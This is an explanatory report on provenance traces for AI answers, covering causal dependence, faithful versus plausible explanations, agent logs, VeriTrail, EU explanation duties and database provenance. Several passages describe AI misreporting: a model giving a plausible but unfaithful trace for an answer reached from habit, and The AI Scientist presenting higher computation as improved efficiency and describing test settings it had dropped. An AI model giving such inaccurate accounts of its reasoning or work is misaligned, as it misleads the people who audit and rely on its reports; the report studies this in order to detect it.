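# Provenance traces for AI model claims: which facts a conclusion depends on, and what would change if one were different

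## What does a provenance trace say about a claim?

A provenance trace is a record of the facts a claim depends on and the intermediate conclusions that connect them to the claim. Developers attach traces to AI models' answers so that readers can see these facts, how they combine, and which changes to them would overturn the answer. A log, by contrast, is a chronological list of what a system received, did and returned, and need not show which items affected the result.

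The models in question are language models, programs that take in a text, called the prompt, and answer by computing a likely continuation of it piece by piece. Some facts are in the prompt because the user typed them. Others are added by retrieval, in which a search program finds documents relevant to the question and places them in the prompt before the model answers. Stored facts are those the model learned in training and holds in its weights, the large array of numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model can answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany when the prompt contains only the question.

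### A cargo with a deadline

Suppose that a user asks a model whether a cargo will reach its destination in time, and supplies five facts:

- F1: The ship leaves on 3 March.
- F2: The crossing takes 10 days.
- F3: The deadline is 14 March.
- F4: The cargo has a customs certificate.
- F5: The port has an express desk.

The prompt also contains a rule that customs clears the cargo on the day it arrives if there is a certificate or an express desk, and otherwise takes three days. Delivery happens when customs has cleared the cargo, and delivery on 14 March still counts as in time. The model answers that delivery will be in time.

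The trace of this answer is a small graph. F1 and F2 jointly lead to an intermediate conclusion, arrival on 13 March. F4 and F5 lead to another, same-day clearance, but either of them is enough for it, so the graph needs an "or" at this point where it had an "and" before. Arrival and clearance together give delivery on 13 March, and a comparison of that date with F3 gives the claim. In a formula:

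delivery date = F1 + F2 + c, where c = 0 if F4 or F5 holds and c = 3 if neither does

The claim "in time" follows if the delivery date is no later than F3. When every step is this explicit, a reader can work out how a change would affect the claim.

| Change | Delivery date | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 March | In time |
| F2 becomes 11 days | 14 March | In time |
| F2 becomes 12 days | 15 March | Late |
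| F1 becomes 4 March and F2 becomes 11 days | 15 March | Late |
| F2 removed | Unknown | Neither |
| F4 removed | 13 March | In time |
| F5 removed | 13 March | In time |
| F4 and F5 removed | 16 March | Late |

Flipping a fact means replacing it with an incompatible one, such as changing a crossing time of 10 days to 12. Changing it to 11 days is also a flip, but the conclusion still holds. Knowing that the answer "depends on F2" therefore tells a reader little unless they also know how far F2 has to move to change the answer. The schedule has one day of slack, shared between the departure date and the crossing time. Delivery is still on time with either a 4 March departure or an 11-day crossing, but it is late with both. Changing only one fact at a time, by only a day, would show no dependence on either.

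Removing a fact is different from changing it. Without F2, the arrival date can't be computed, so the remaining facts support neither "in time" nor "late", whereas changing F2 to 12 days supports the opposite answer. For F4, removal and change have the same effect because the example assumes that the cargo lacks any certificate that isn't mentioned. Real prompts are seldom this simple. In ablation, researchers remove part of the input and run the model again to see what changes. A model without F2 may fill the gap with a stored fact, such as a usual crossing time for the route, and give the same answer as before.

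### Necessary, sufficient, overdetermined

A fact is necessary if the model would not have reached the conclusion without it. F1, F2 and F3 are necessary to the calculation above. A sufficient set is a set of facts that yields the conclusion without the rest of the input. Given the customs rule, F1, F2, F3 and F4 form one sufficient set, and F1, F2, F3 and F5 form another. The set containing the certificate would not be sufficient without it, but the model could still reach the conclusion from the other set.

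This is overdetermination, where two facts would each have been enough, so removing either one alone changes nothing. The most familiar test for a cause fails in such cases. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, describe this but-for test, which courts use in injury cases: an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. Their example is a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, where either would have sufficed. The forest would still have burned if either one had been absent, so by the but-for test neither was a cause. They model the fire as the maximum of two variables, each of which is 1 if its event happened and 0 if it did not. Same-day clearance is likewise the maximum of F4 and F5.

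One repair, in the definition that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, is to suppose that one of the two events didn't happen. Without the lightning, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match was a cause, and by the same reasoning so was the lightning. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, no longer allows suppositions of that kind. Other variables may be held fixed only at the values they actually had. On this definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause and each is only part of it, whereas in a forest that needs both to catch fire, each is a cause by itself. Halpern counts it as an advantage that the definition separates the two situations. A trace has the same reason to mark its "or". A flat list of F1 to F5 wouldn't show the reader that the conclusion still holds without the certificate but depends on the departure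 date.

The case is harder still when both facts were available but the conclusion came from only one of them. In a standard example, which both papers discuss, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Removing her throw therefore doesn't change the outcome, even though her rock was the one that hit. Halpern solves this by adding an intermediate variable for whether Billy's rock hits, and holding it at its actual value, "no", while removing Suzy's throw. The bottle then survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

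A model might likewise infer same-day clearance from the certificate alone, without using the express desk. Ablating F4 would not reveal this, because the model could use F5 instead on the new run. Applying Halpern's solution requires knowing an intermediate step in the model's computation and holding it fixed, but that step is not in the prompt or the answer.

### Truth, support and influence

The table of changes describes a calculation. It also describes the model only if the process that produced the model's answer depends on the facts in the same way as the calculation. A reader therefore has three separate things to find out.

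The graph can't show whether the facts the user supplied are true. If the crossing takes 12 days, F2 is false and the cargo will be late, even though the graph is still a valid argument from those facts. The way to check F2 is to ask the shipping line.

A fact supports a claim when it gives a reason to believe the claim. To judge support, a reader takes the facts as given and asks whether they justify the conclusion. F2 supports "in time" only together with the other dates. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for language models that use tools and act in several steps, defines support so that a third party can judge it from the contents alone, once the annotators have agreed how strong the justification must be. A fact can support a claim even if the model never read it. The model citing a fact, or the fact changing the output, is not enough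 to show support.

An input influences an output if changing the input would have changed the output. Reading alone can't establish this. Wang and colleagues would generally establish it by replay and ablation, and they point out that the result doesn't show whether the input was true.

The word "attribution" has covered both relations, in two largely separate research communities. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Its corroborative evaluator, v(z, s), equals 1 if source s corroborates claim z and 0 otherwise. The definition does not include the model, so if a different model gave the same answer, the same sources would corroborate it. The paper's contributive evaluator compares the model with a counterfactual one whose training data lacked s. F1 to F5 are in the prompt rather than the training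 data, but we can make the same kind of comparison by running the model with and without a fact and comparing the answers.

This comparison requires deciding what counts as a different answer. In an example from the same paper, a model gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If the counterfactual model answered "3,475,000 meters", the claim would be unchanged. If it answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", the original claim would no longer follow from the new answer, so the missing source would count as having contributed. The same issue arises with the cargo. An 11-day crossing changes the delivery date but not the verdict "in time". F2 therefore influences an answer that mentions the date, even over a range where it doesn't affect the verdict.

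Support and influence can each occur without the other. Suppose the user adds that she hopes the cargo will be in time, and that the model would have answered "late" without this remark. The remark influenced the answer but doesn't support it. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in a tool output that changes a decision without justifying it, and recommend recording the dependence but not a support link. The reverse case, where a fact supports the answer but didn't influence it, is a bigger problem for provenance traces because nothing in the trace looks wrong.

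### The right trace for an answer from habit

Suppose a model's training data contained many questions about deliveries, nearly all with reassuring answers, and the model now answers "in time" to almost any such question. Given F1 to F5, it answers "in time" because of this pattern, then produces the trace described above. All five facts are true and support the claim, and the arithmetic is correct. But when the user changes F2 to 12 days, the model still answers "in time".

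The trace is correct but unfaithful. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what influenced the model's answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and note that either property can occur without the other. A trace that named the user's hopes as the source of the answer might be faithful, but few readers would find it convincing as an argument. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu in which a correct argument for solving the task is independent of the model's decision-making process. Supplying such an argument for the answer from habit therefore does not make the explanation faithful.

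In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe a model with retrieval that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have used a stored fact and then found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. They consider a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

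Philosophers have long made a similar distinction about people. *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) defines that relation as the one between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it, as distinct from good reasons the person merely has. Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. Holding a belief for bad reasons does not make it false. One can accept the parallel without deciding whether language models have beliefs.

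An unfaithful trace probably doesn't matter to a reader who has a true answer with a sound argument and cares only about this one cargo. They can check the facts and the arithmetic, and the model's habits don't affect the delivery date. The trace's unfaithfulness matters when the reader treats the trace as evidence about the model. From the trace, it looks as though the model would have answered "late" for a 12-day crossing, and someone who relies on that for the next hundred cargoes will miss the late ones. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

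Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need an explanation, and that such judgements measure plausibility instead. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested on the model, but these tests are also indirect. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they rely on proxies that make different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

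Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that faithfulness should be judged as a strict yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will always differ from that process on some input. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and over which range of inputs. The habit in the example need not be absolute either. A model might answer "late" for a 40-day crossing and "in time" for a 12-day one, in which case the trace would correctly show that F2 influences the answer but be wrong about the point where the answer changes.

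## What does a log of prompts and tool calls leave out?

In the cargo example, the user supplied every fact, but many models now work as agents and find facts themselves. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with an ordinary program. The model outputs a request for a search or another tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. Suppose the user gives only a booking number. A log of the run might contain the following:

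| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | User message | Will booking 7731 be delivered in time? |
| 09:00:02 | Model call | Request to search for the booking |
| 09:00:03 | Search | Booking form (departure 3 March, deadline 14 March); port guide (express desk); carrier's brochure (crossings take 10 days) |
| 09:00:04 | Model call | Request for the ship's crossing time and the customs file |
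| 09:00:05 | Tool result | Crossing time: 10 days |
| 09:00:07 | Tool result | Customs file: certificate present |
| 09:00:10 | Model call | Yes, delivery will be on 13 March |

This log shows what the search and the tools returned, and when. If the crossing actually takes 12 days, a reader can see from the log that the tool returned the wrong figure.

The brochure and the tool both gave 10 days, and the log doesn't show which of them the model relied on, if either. It has no entries for the intermediate conclusions, arrival on 13 March and same-day clearance, and it doesn't mark the certificate and the express desk as alternatives. A reader can't tell what the model would have answered if the tool had returned 12 days, because the model was never run with that value. The customs file arrived last before the answer, but that order doesn't show that the answer depended on it.

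### What the standards record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general model of provenance called PROV in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as the booking form. An activity, such as the search, occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. An agent can be a person, a company or running software, so the term is broader than "AI agent".

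In PROV, usage is the moment when an activity begins to use an entity, and generation is the moment when it finishes producing one. Derivation connects two entities when one was made by transforming or building on the other. Moreau and Missier explain the difference with a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. Derivation therefore requires some influence as well as usage followed by generation. PROV provides a way to record that influence but no test for it, so whoever writes the record has to judge whether it was present. The brochure in the cargo run may, like the paint, have been used without influencing the result.

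OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs record their own operation. It records each operation as a span, with its timing, and nests the spans to show which operation started which. The project calls the whole structure a trace, but in this report's terms it is a log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for each call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add names for invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving documents.

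These conventions require the name of the operation and of the model's provider. They recommend recording settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) going in and out. The messages themselves are recorded only if a developer turns that option on. Without it, a log of the cargo run might show that a search took place and how long the prompt was, but not the figure of 10 days.

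Even a log with the full content of every prompt and tool call doesn't record which input each value came from. An example in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* records a user's question about the weather in Paris and then a call to a weather tool with "Paris" as the location. Readers will assume that the location came from the question, which is surely right, but the record doesn't link the two. This kind of assumption is riskier when two sources contain the same value or when the model could have supplied it from memory.

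The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, says that version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with combined records of the chat, because the events had made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.40 added the retrieval span. Boyu Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release there.

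### A graph with nine relations

In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose turning such records into a graph that keeps different relations separate, which they call execution provenance. It has two main kinds of node. Evidence units, such as a document, a tool's result or a claim, have content that a reader can compare with other content. Execution units are events, such as a search or a reasoning step, and have an actor and a time interval. One log entry often mixes the two. For example, the entry for the crossing time becomes a tool call and a tool output in the graph, with an edge showing that the call produced the output.

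Each edge has one of nine labels, and different labels require different kinds of evidence.

| Relation | Meaning | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| USE | The program supplied an item to a step | Read the log |
| GENERATE | A step produced an item | Read the log |
| UPDATE | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log if it numbers versions, otherwise infer |
| DERIVE | Someone or something made one content by transforming another | Compare contents, or take the agent's word |
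| TRIGGER | An item or step caused another step to happen at all | Read the log if the program starts the step automatically, otherwise rerun |
| DEPEND-ON | A step would have behaved differently had something been absent or different | Rerun with a change, or track the flow of information |
| SUPPORT | One content gives enough reason to accept another | Judge the two contents |
| CONTRADICT | Two contents cannot both be true of the same time | Judge the two contents |
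| INVALIDATE | Later evidence with enough authority makes an item unusable as a reason | Judge contents, authority and dates |

SUPPORT, USE and DEPEND-ON are the easiest to confuse. A USE edge exists if the program supplied the item to the step. If the search returned the brochure but a filter removed it before the model ran, there is no USE edge. To test for DEPEND-ON, one flips or ablates the item. A judge of SUPPORT looks only at the two contents, not at the run.

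USE is a weaker relation here than the everyday word suggests. In the cargo run, the program put the brochure in the prompt, so the answering step used it in the survey's sense. But if the model gives the same answer without the brochure, the step did not depend on it. Wang and colleagues point out that a step may consume ten items and depend on one. The others may be irrelevant, the answer may not draw on them, or they may repeat information available elsewhere. If the brochure's 10-day figure is also available elsewhere, it is overdetermined, and a rerun without the brochure may show no dependence even if the model originally took the figure from it.

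DERIVE can also hold without SUPPORT. If a page gives the crossing time as "10 to 14 days" and the agent notes "10 days", the note derives from the page, but the page does not support it. A reader who finds the source and recognises the number could easily miss this. Wang and colleagues treat a claim that can be traced to a real passage but isn't justified by it as a distinct type of error.

The SUPPORT relation connects one source to one target, so it cannot show that the departure date and the crossing time establish the arrival date only together. None of the nine labels marks the certificate and the express desk as alternatives, either. A graph of this kind needs an addition, such as a node for "and" or "or", before a reader can work out which changes would overturn the claim.

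### From the run to the evidence

Wang and colleagues write the graph as G = (V, E, τ, λ, α), where V contains the nodes, E contains the edges, τ gives each node its type, λ gives each edge its relation, and α holds attributes such as times and sources. Evidence tracing is a projection, π(G), that turns this graph into a smaller one about evidence. It keeps SUPPORT, CONTRADICT, INVALIDATE and DERIVE edges and drops the other five relations. Dropping those relations would leave gaps wherever content passed through a step that nobody had judged, so the projection also adds candidate edges.

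The projection adds a candidate edge where content could have flowed from one item to another during the run. If a step consumed the brochure and produced the answer, the brochure could have contributed to the answer. The projection then connects the two with the label SUPPORT-CANDIDATE, unless someone has already recorded that the brochure supports or invalidates the answer. The label means only that the content was available. In the survey's worked example, the projection keeps seven of the graph's 20 edges and adds four candidates.

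The projection discards information that can't be recovered from the evidence view. Two runs that used different tools in a different order can have the same evidence view. The projection also removes DEPEND-ON edges. If reruns show that the answer changed because the user added that she hoped the cargo would be in time, the full graph contains that dependence. The evidence view includes her remark at most as a candidate, with the same label as a brochure the model ignored. A provenance trace that contains only evidence therefore can't show that the answer came from something else.

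Wang and colleagues also attach an origin to every edge. An edge is instrumented if the program recorded it, inferred if a person or a model worked it out afterwards, and declared if the agent reported it about itself. Citations and written reasoning are declared, which the survey regards as the weakest origin. Even logging every token would never produce a DEPEND-ON or SUPPORT edge, so they advise anyone building an agent that others will audit to keep logging steps and to spend money instead on being able to rerun them and on a procedure for judging support.

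The survey covers 71 works, of which 51 are peer-reviewed papers, 17 are preprints and three are standards or specifications. The team began with 15 of them and followed citations in both directions. It finds three gaps:

- Few systems combine detailed provenance with several purposes, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions.
- None of the 25 entries in its catalogue of benchmarks tests the complete chain from evidence through tools and memory to the result.
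- The systems rarely report any protection of their traces against later changes.

The first finding is the least certain, because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose. The team also had no independent second coder and doesn't claim that its search was complete. The second gap would be hard to close even with more effort, because several different graphs can be defensible for the same run. Annotators disagree about how finely to divide the run and whether an unnecessary passage counts as a dependency. A benchmark that accepted only one graph as correct would partly measure agreement with its annotators. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues consider accepting only the smallest graph that explains the output, but they note that this would discard genuine cases of overdetermination.

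### Why a complete log can still be hard to audit

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that "deep research" agents, which search the literature, run experiments and write reports, should link their claims to evidence. An agent can write a report in minutes, but checking it takes much longer because the reader has to find the passage that supports each sentence and work out what the agent left out. Existing logs record the searches, papers and code, which helps someone repeat the work, but they don't record which source supports a given claim or how.

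In one example, The AI Scientist, an automated research system, tried to make neural network training more energy-efficient. Its experiment increased accuracy but used more computation, yet the report presented this as improved efficiency, with accuracy as the main evidence. Every entry in a log of the experiment could be correct without revealing the problem. To see it, a reader needs links from the claim to the measurement and from the measurement to the original aim. In another run, the plan included several settings for a test, and later code changes left only one, but the report described them all. Here the log contains the contradiction, but someone has to compare entries many steps apart to find it.

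Rasheed and colleagues argue that rerunning the agent doesn't solve this, because the model may make different choices the second time. They propose a standard with four measures: provenance coverage, provenance soundness, contradiction transparency and audit effort. These match their requirements for an auditable report. Key claims should link to specific evidence, the links should preserve how the evidence bears on the claim, conflicts between sources should stay visible, and checking should take little enough effort to do routinely. The last measure is unusual because it includes the reader's work. A trace with a correct link for every claim could still fail if following the links took a week. The paper is a perspective, and these examples show why the links are needed, but not that reports built to the standard are easier to check.

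### VeriTrail: building the trace afterwards

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a system that builds such links from saved outputs. It is meant for processes in which a model writes intermediate texts and then works from them, for example by summarising the chapters of a book and combining the summaries. The input is a graph whose nodes are pieces of text. An edge from one text to another means that the first was an input to the step that wrote the second, so the edges carry the same information as the survey's USE and GENERATE relations. Nothing in this graph says that one text supports another. VeriTrail has to work that out, in these steps:

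1. Another program, Claimify, splits the final text into separate factual claims. VeriTrail then breaks each claim into simpler parts where it can.
2. It takes the texts that went directly into the final output, divides them into numbered sentences and asks a language model which sentences strongly imply that the claim or one of its parts is true or false. The model returns sentence numbers and a summary. VeriTrail discards any number that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation.
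3. A language model judges the claim "Fully Supported", "Not Fully Supported" or "Inconclusive" on this evidence.
4. VeriTrail moves one step back towards the sources. After a supported or inconclusive verdict, it looks only at the inputs of texts that provided evidence. After an unsupported verdict, it looks at the inputs of all the texts it has just checked, in case it missed something.
5. It repeats the search and the verdict until it has traced the evidence to the original documents, runs out of texts, or has reached a set number of unsupported verdicts in a row, called q.

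The selected sentences form a path from a supported claim back to the source, and the sequence of verdicts on an unsupported claim suggests where the error entered. Suppose the shipping agent makes notes on several documents, combines the notes into a summary and answers from the summary. The summary supports "delivery on 13 March", and so do the notes, which give a crossing time of 10 days, but the original timetable gives 12. VeriTrail last found the claim supported when it checked the notes, so it locates the error in the stage that produced them.

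Working backwards also avoids checking the claim against every saved text. One process in the experiments produced more than 100,000 of them. Checking them one at a time would miss claims that depend on several sources together, as the arrival date does.

Metropolitansky and Larson built two datasets to test the method. FABLES+ contains 734 claims from summaries of 22 books, and the books average 118,000 tokens each. DiverseSumm+ contains 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. People judged whether the sources supported each claim, though the team reused judgements from an earlier dataset for about half of the book claims. The table shows each method's macro F1 and the share of unsupported claims it found. Macro F1 weighs supported and unsupported claims equally and penalises both misses and false alarms.

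| Method | Macro F1, books | Macro F1, news | Unsupported claims found, books | Unsupported claims found, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | 74.0 | 76.6 | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 70.8% | 55.9% |
| Model with the 15 most similar passages | 69.6 | 75.1 | 69.8% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole source | 61.1 | 49.8 | 31.2% | 70.1% |

VeriTrail has the best macro F1 on both datasets, though its lead is much smaller on the news articles. With q = 1, VeriTrail finds most of the unsupported claims, but more than half of its warnings about the books are false alarms. With q = 3, about three quarters of those warnings are correct, but it misses 44% of the unsupported claims in the news answers. The models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps might be different with newer ones.

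These scores measure the verdicts. The human labels record whether the sources support a claim, but not the correct path or the stage where an error entered, so the scores don't show how often the paths are right. Metropolitansky and Larson also call a claim "faithful" when its source supports it, which is support in the terms used here. VeriTrail never reruns the original process with a text removed, so if the model wrote a claim from a stored fact and the notes happened to contain the same fact, VeriTrail would still draw a path through the notes. Metropolitansky and Larson are careful to say only that VeriTrail shows how content *may* have been derived from the source.

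### What a log does better

VeriTrail works only because someone saved every intermediate text. A log can include entries whose importance nobody has noticed yet. A trace keeps what its builder judged relevant, so if the builder left out the brochure, an investigator who later suspects it has nothing to examine. But a log covers only what passed through the program. It includes message content only if the developer chose to record it, and it leaves out the computation inside the model.

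Logs also make it possible to rerun a step. An investigator who has the exact prompt, the tool results and the model's settings can change only the crossing time and keep everything else fixed. The answer may still differ by chance. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a field for the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but by their description, reusing a seed only makes the same result more likely. Repeating the step with nothing changed can show how much the answer varies by chance.

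A log is also easier to protect against tampering than a provenance trace. A program can write each entry once, as the event happens, and include a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match the code in the next one. None of the systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues is reported to do this, so readers have to trust whoever holds the record. One could sign a provenance trace in the same way, but the signature would only prove that nobody had altered the trace since it was signed, not that its links were correct.

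A trace is inferred from a log, so it can be wrong even when the log is correct. Suppose the log correctly lists both the brochure and the ship's own timetable, and reruns show that the model took its figure of 10 days from the brochure. If the trace lists the timetable as the source, a reader who relies on it will check the wrong document.

### Recording and explaining under EU law

European law has separate duties for the two kinds of record. For logs, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring staff or assessing people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to recognising risks and monitoring the system in operation. For most systems the article doesn't list specific entries, and it doesn't require a record of which facts led to a given output.

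Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, makes a decision that affects them based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 15(1)(h) of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them, including those based on profiling. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes the system's output into account, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

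The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 12, were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to The National Law Review, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to keep its original date of 2 August 2026. It depends on systems being classified as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect before the postponed rules apply.

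The EU Court of Justice considered the GDPR duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which it decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A complete log would therefore not meet the duty. A plausible argument for the refusal would also fail if the credit check had worked differently, because the explanation has to describe what was "actually" done.

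The Court also suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the national court could find it transparent enough to tell the person to what extent a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is a possible way to comply, not a requirement in every case, but it involves the same information as the table of changes for the cargo. A company that computes credit scores with a fixed formula can find this out by entering other values. If a language model made the assessment, the company would have to run it again with the changed data, because the log contains only the result for the customer's actual data.

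## How are dependencies worked out when every step is explicit?

When a program or a proof derives a conclusion, the facts that the conclusion depends on can be worked out exactly. Each step applies a known rule to known inputs, so a program can record which facts it combines as it runs. Database researchers developed many of the methods for doing this, because people who query large databases often want to know where an unexpected result came from.

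Suppose the shipping company keeps F1 to F5 as rows in a database. A query, which is a request in a formal language, works out the delivery date, compares it with the deadline and returns "in time".

### Minimal sets of facts

The simplest record of a result is its lineage, the set of all rows that contributed to it. For "in time", the lineage is F1 to F5, which doesn't show that F1, F2 and F3 need only one of F4 and F5. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) therefore treats lineage separately from why-provenance, which can contain several sets of rows for one result. It defines a witness as a set of rows that is enough to produce the result, and a minimal witness as a witness that contains no smaller one. All five facts together are a witness, but not a minimal one. The minimal witnesses are the cargo's two sufficient sets, {F1, F2, F3, F4} and {F1, F2, F3, F5}. A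 fact is necessary if it belongs to every minimal witness, as F1, F2 and F3 do.

### A polynomial for "and" and "or"

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, also record how the facts combine, and they call this how-provenance. (They use "why-provenance" for the plain list of contributing rows, so the term's meaning varies between papers.) Each row starts with its own identifier as a label. When the query needs two rows together, it multiplies their labels. When different rows lead to the same result, it adds them. For the cargo, this works as follows:

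1. The arrival date needs both F1 and F2, which gives F1·F2.
2. Same-day clearance follows from F4 or from F5, which gives F4 + F5.
3. The delivery date needs both arrival and clearance, which gives F1·F2·(F4 + F5).
4. The comparison with the deadline also needs F3, which gives F1·F2·F3·(F4 + F5).

Multiplying out the last expression gives F1·F2·F3·F4 + F1·F2·F3·F5. Each term is one way of deriving "in time", and in this example the terms match the two minimal witnesses. Replacing a fact's identifier with 0 and every other identifier with 1 shows what deleting that fact does.

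| Deleted | Calculation | Derivations left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1·1·1·(1 + 1) | 2 |
| F1, F2 or F3 | One of the first three factors is 0 | 0 |
| F4 | 1·1·1·(0 + 1) | 1 |
| F5 | 1·1·1·(1 + 0) | 1 |
| F4 and F5 | 1·1·1·(0 + 0) | 0 |

A value of 0 means that the query no longer returns "in time", which doesn't establish that the cargo is late. The polynomial is 0 without F2, which leaves the delivery date unknown, and also without F4 and F5, which makes the date 16 March. The 16 March date depends on the absence of two facts, and the polynomials cover only queries that don't test for absence. *PAGR* (2026), which applies this algebra to retrieval for language models, mentions an extension with a subtraction-like operation called monus.

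A polynomial can also distinguish results that have the same lineage. In an example from Green and colleagues, rows r and s both contribute to each of two query results. The first result has the polynomial 2r² + rs, which means that the query derives it in three ways, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s together. The second has the polynomial 2s² + rs. If s turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 leaves the first result with 2r², its two derivations from r alone, and the second with no derivations.

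Green and colleagues prove that one can compute the polynomial once and then evaluate it with different meanings for + and ·. This works for any commutative semiring, a system in which the two operations follow the usual rules of school arithmetic without subtraction. With true and false, the polynomial shows whether the result holds; with whole numbers, it counts derivations; and with events, it helps to find the probability that the result holds. Suppose F1 to F3 are certain, the certificate is valid with probability 0.9, the express desk is open with probability 0.8, and these two events are independent. Adding the two probabilities would give 1.7, so + has to mean that at least one of the events happens, which has probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

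### Why a flip needs a new run

The polynomial shows what happens when a row is deleted, but not what happens when a value changes. Green and colleagues treat a comparison as a test that multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. Delivery on 13 March meets a deadline of 14 March, so the test multiplies the label by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The polynomial therefore contains identifiers but no dates, and it doesn't show that the schedule has one day of slack.

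Flipping F2 amounts to deleting the 10-day row and inserting a new one, G2. The deletion makes the old polynomial 0. Whether G2 produces a new derivation depends on a test the query hasn't yet carried out. With an 11-day crossing, a new run gives F1·G2·F3·(F4 + F5), and the cargo still arrives in time. With a 12-day crossing, the test fails and the new run gives 0. Answering "what if the crossing took 12 days?" therefore requires a trace that includes the query and the data as well as the polynomial. The new run is at least exact, since a query of this kind always returns the same result for the same data, whereas a language model may not.

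### Scoring a fact's responsibility

A real query can have a polynomial with hundreds of terms, too many for anyone to read. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, rank the facts by a responsibility score:

responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that can be removed so that the result still holds but removing this fact as well would overturn it. Deleting F2 alone overturns "in time", so its k is 0 and its score is 1. F4 matters only after F5 has been removed, so its k is 1 and its score is 1/2. If ten documents were each enough for same-day clearance, each would score 1/10. A fact that would never matter, whatever else is removed, scores 0.

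The definition adapts the step in the forest fire example where we suppose the lightning hadn't struck. Meliou and colleagues also let the user choose which facts are open to doubt, and only those can be removed. If a reader is certain about the express desk, F4's score drops from 1/2 to 0, because same-day clearance would hold with or without the certificate. Two readers with different doubts can therefore get different scores for the same fact and both be correct.

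The main example is a film database. A user thinking of Tim Burton looks up the genres of films by directors named Burton and is surprised to find "Musical" among them. Ten rows of directors and films contribute to this result. *Sweeney Todd*, Tim Burton's only musical in the data, scores 1/3, because two other directors, David and Humphrey Burton, have to be removed before deleting the film would remove "Musical" from the result. The three directors also score 1/3. *Manon Lescaut*, one of three musicals by Humphrey Burton, scores only 1/5. From the top-ranked rows, the user can see that Tim Burton did make a musical and that the query also matched two other people with his surname.

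The score does not reflect how likely a fact is to be wrong or how far its value would have to change. A departure date that the port has confirmed and a crossing time from an old brochure can both score 1. The score can also be slow to compute. Meliou and colleagues show that, for queries that only select and join rows, finding all the causes is fast, but computing responsibility is NP-hard for some of these queries, so no known method is fast in every case.

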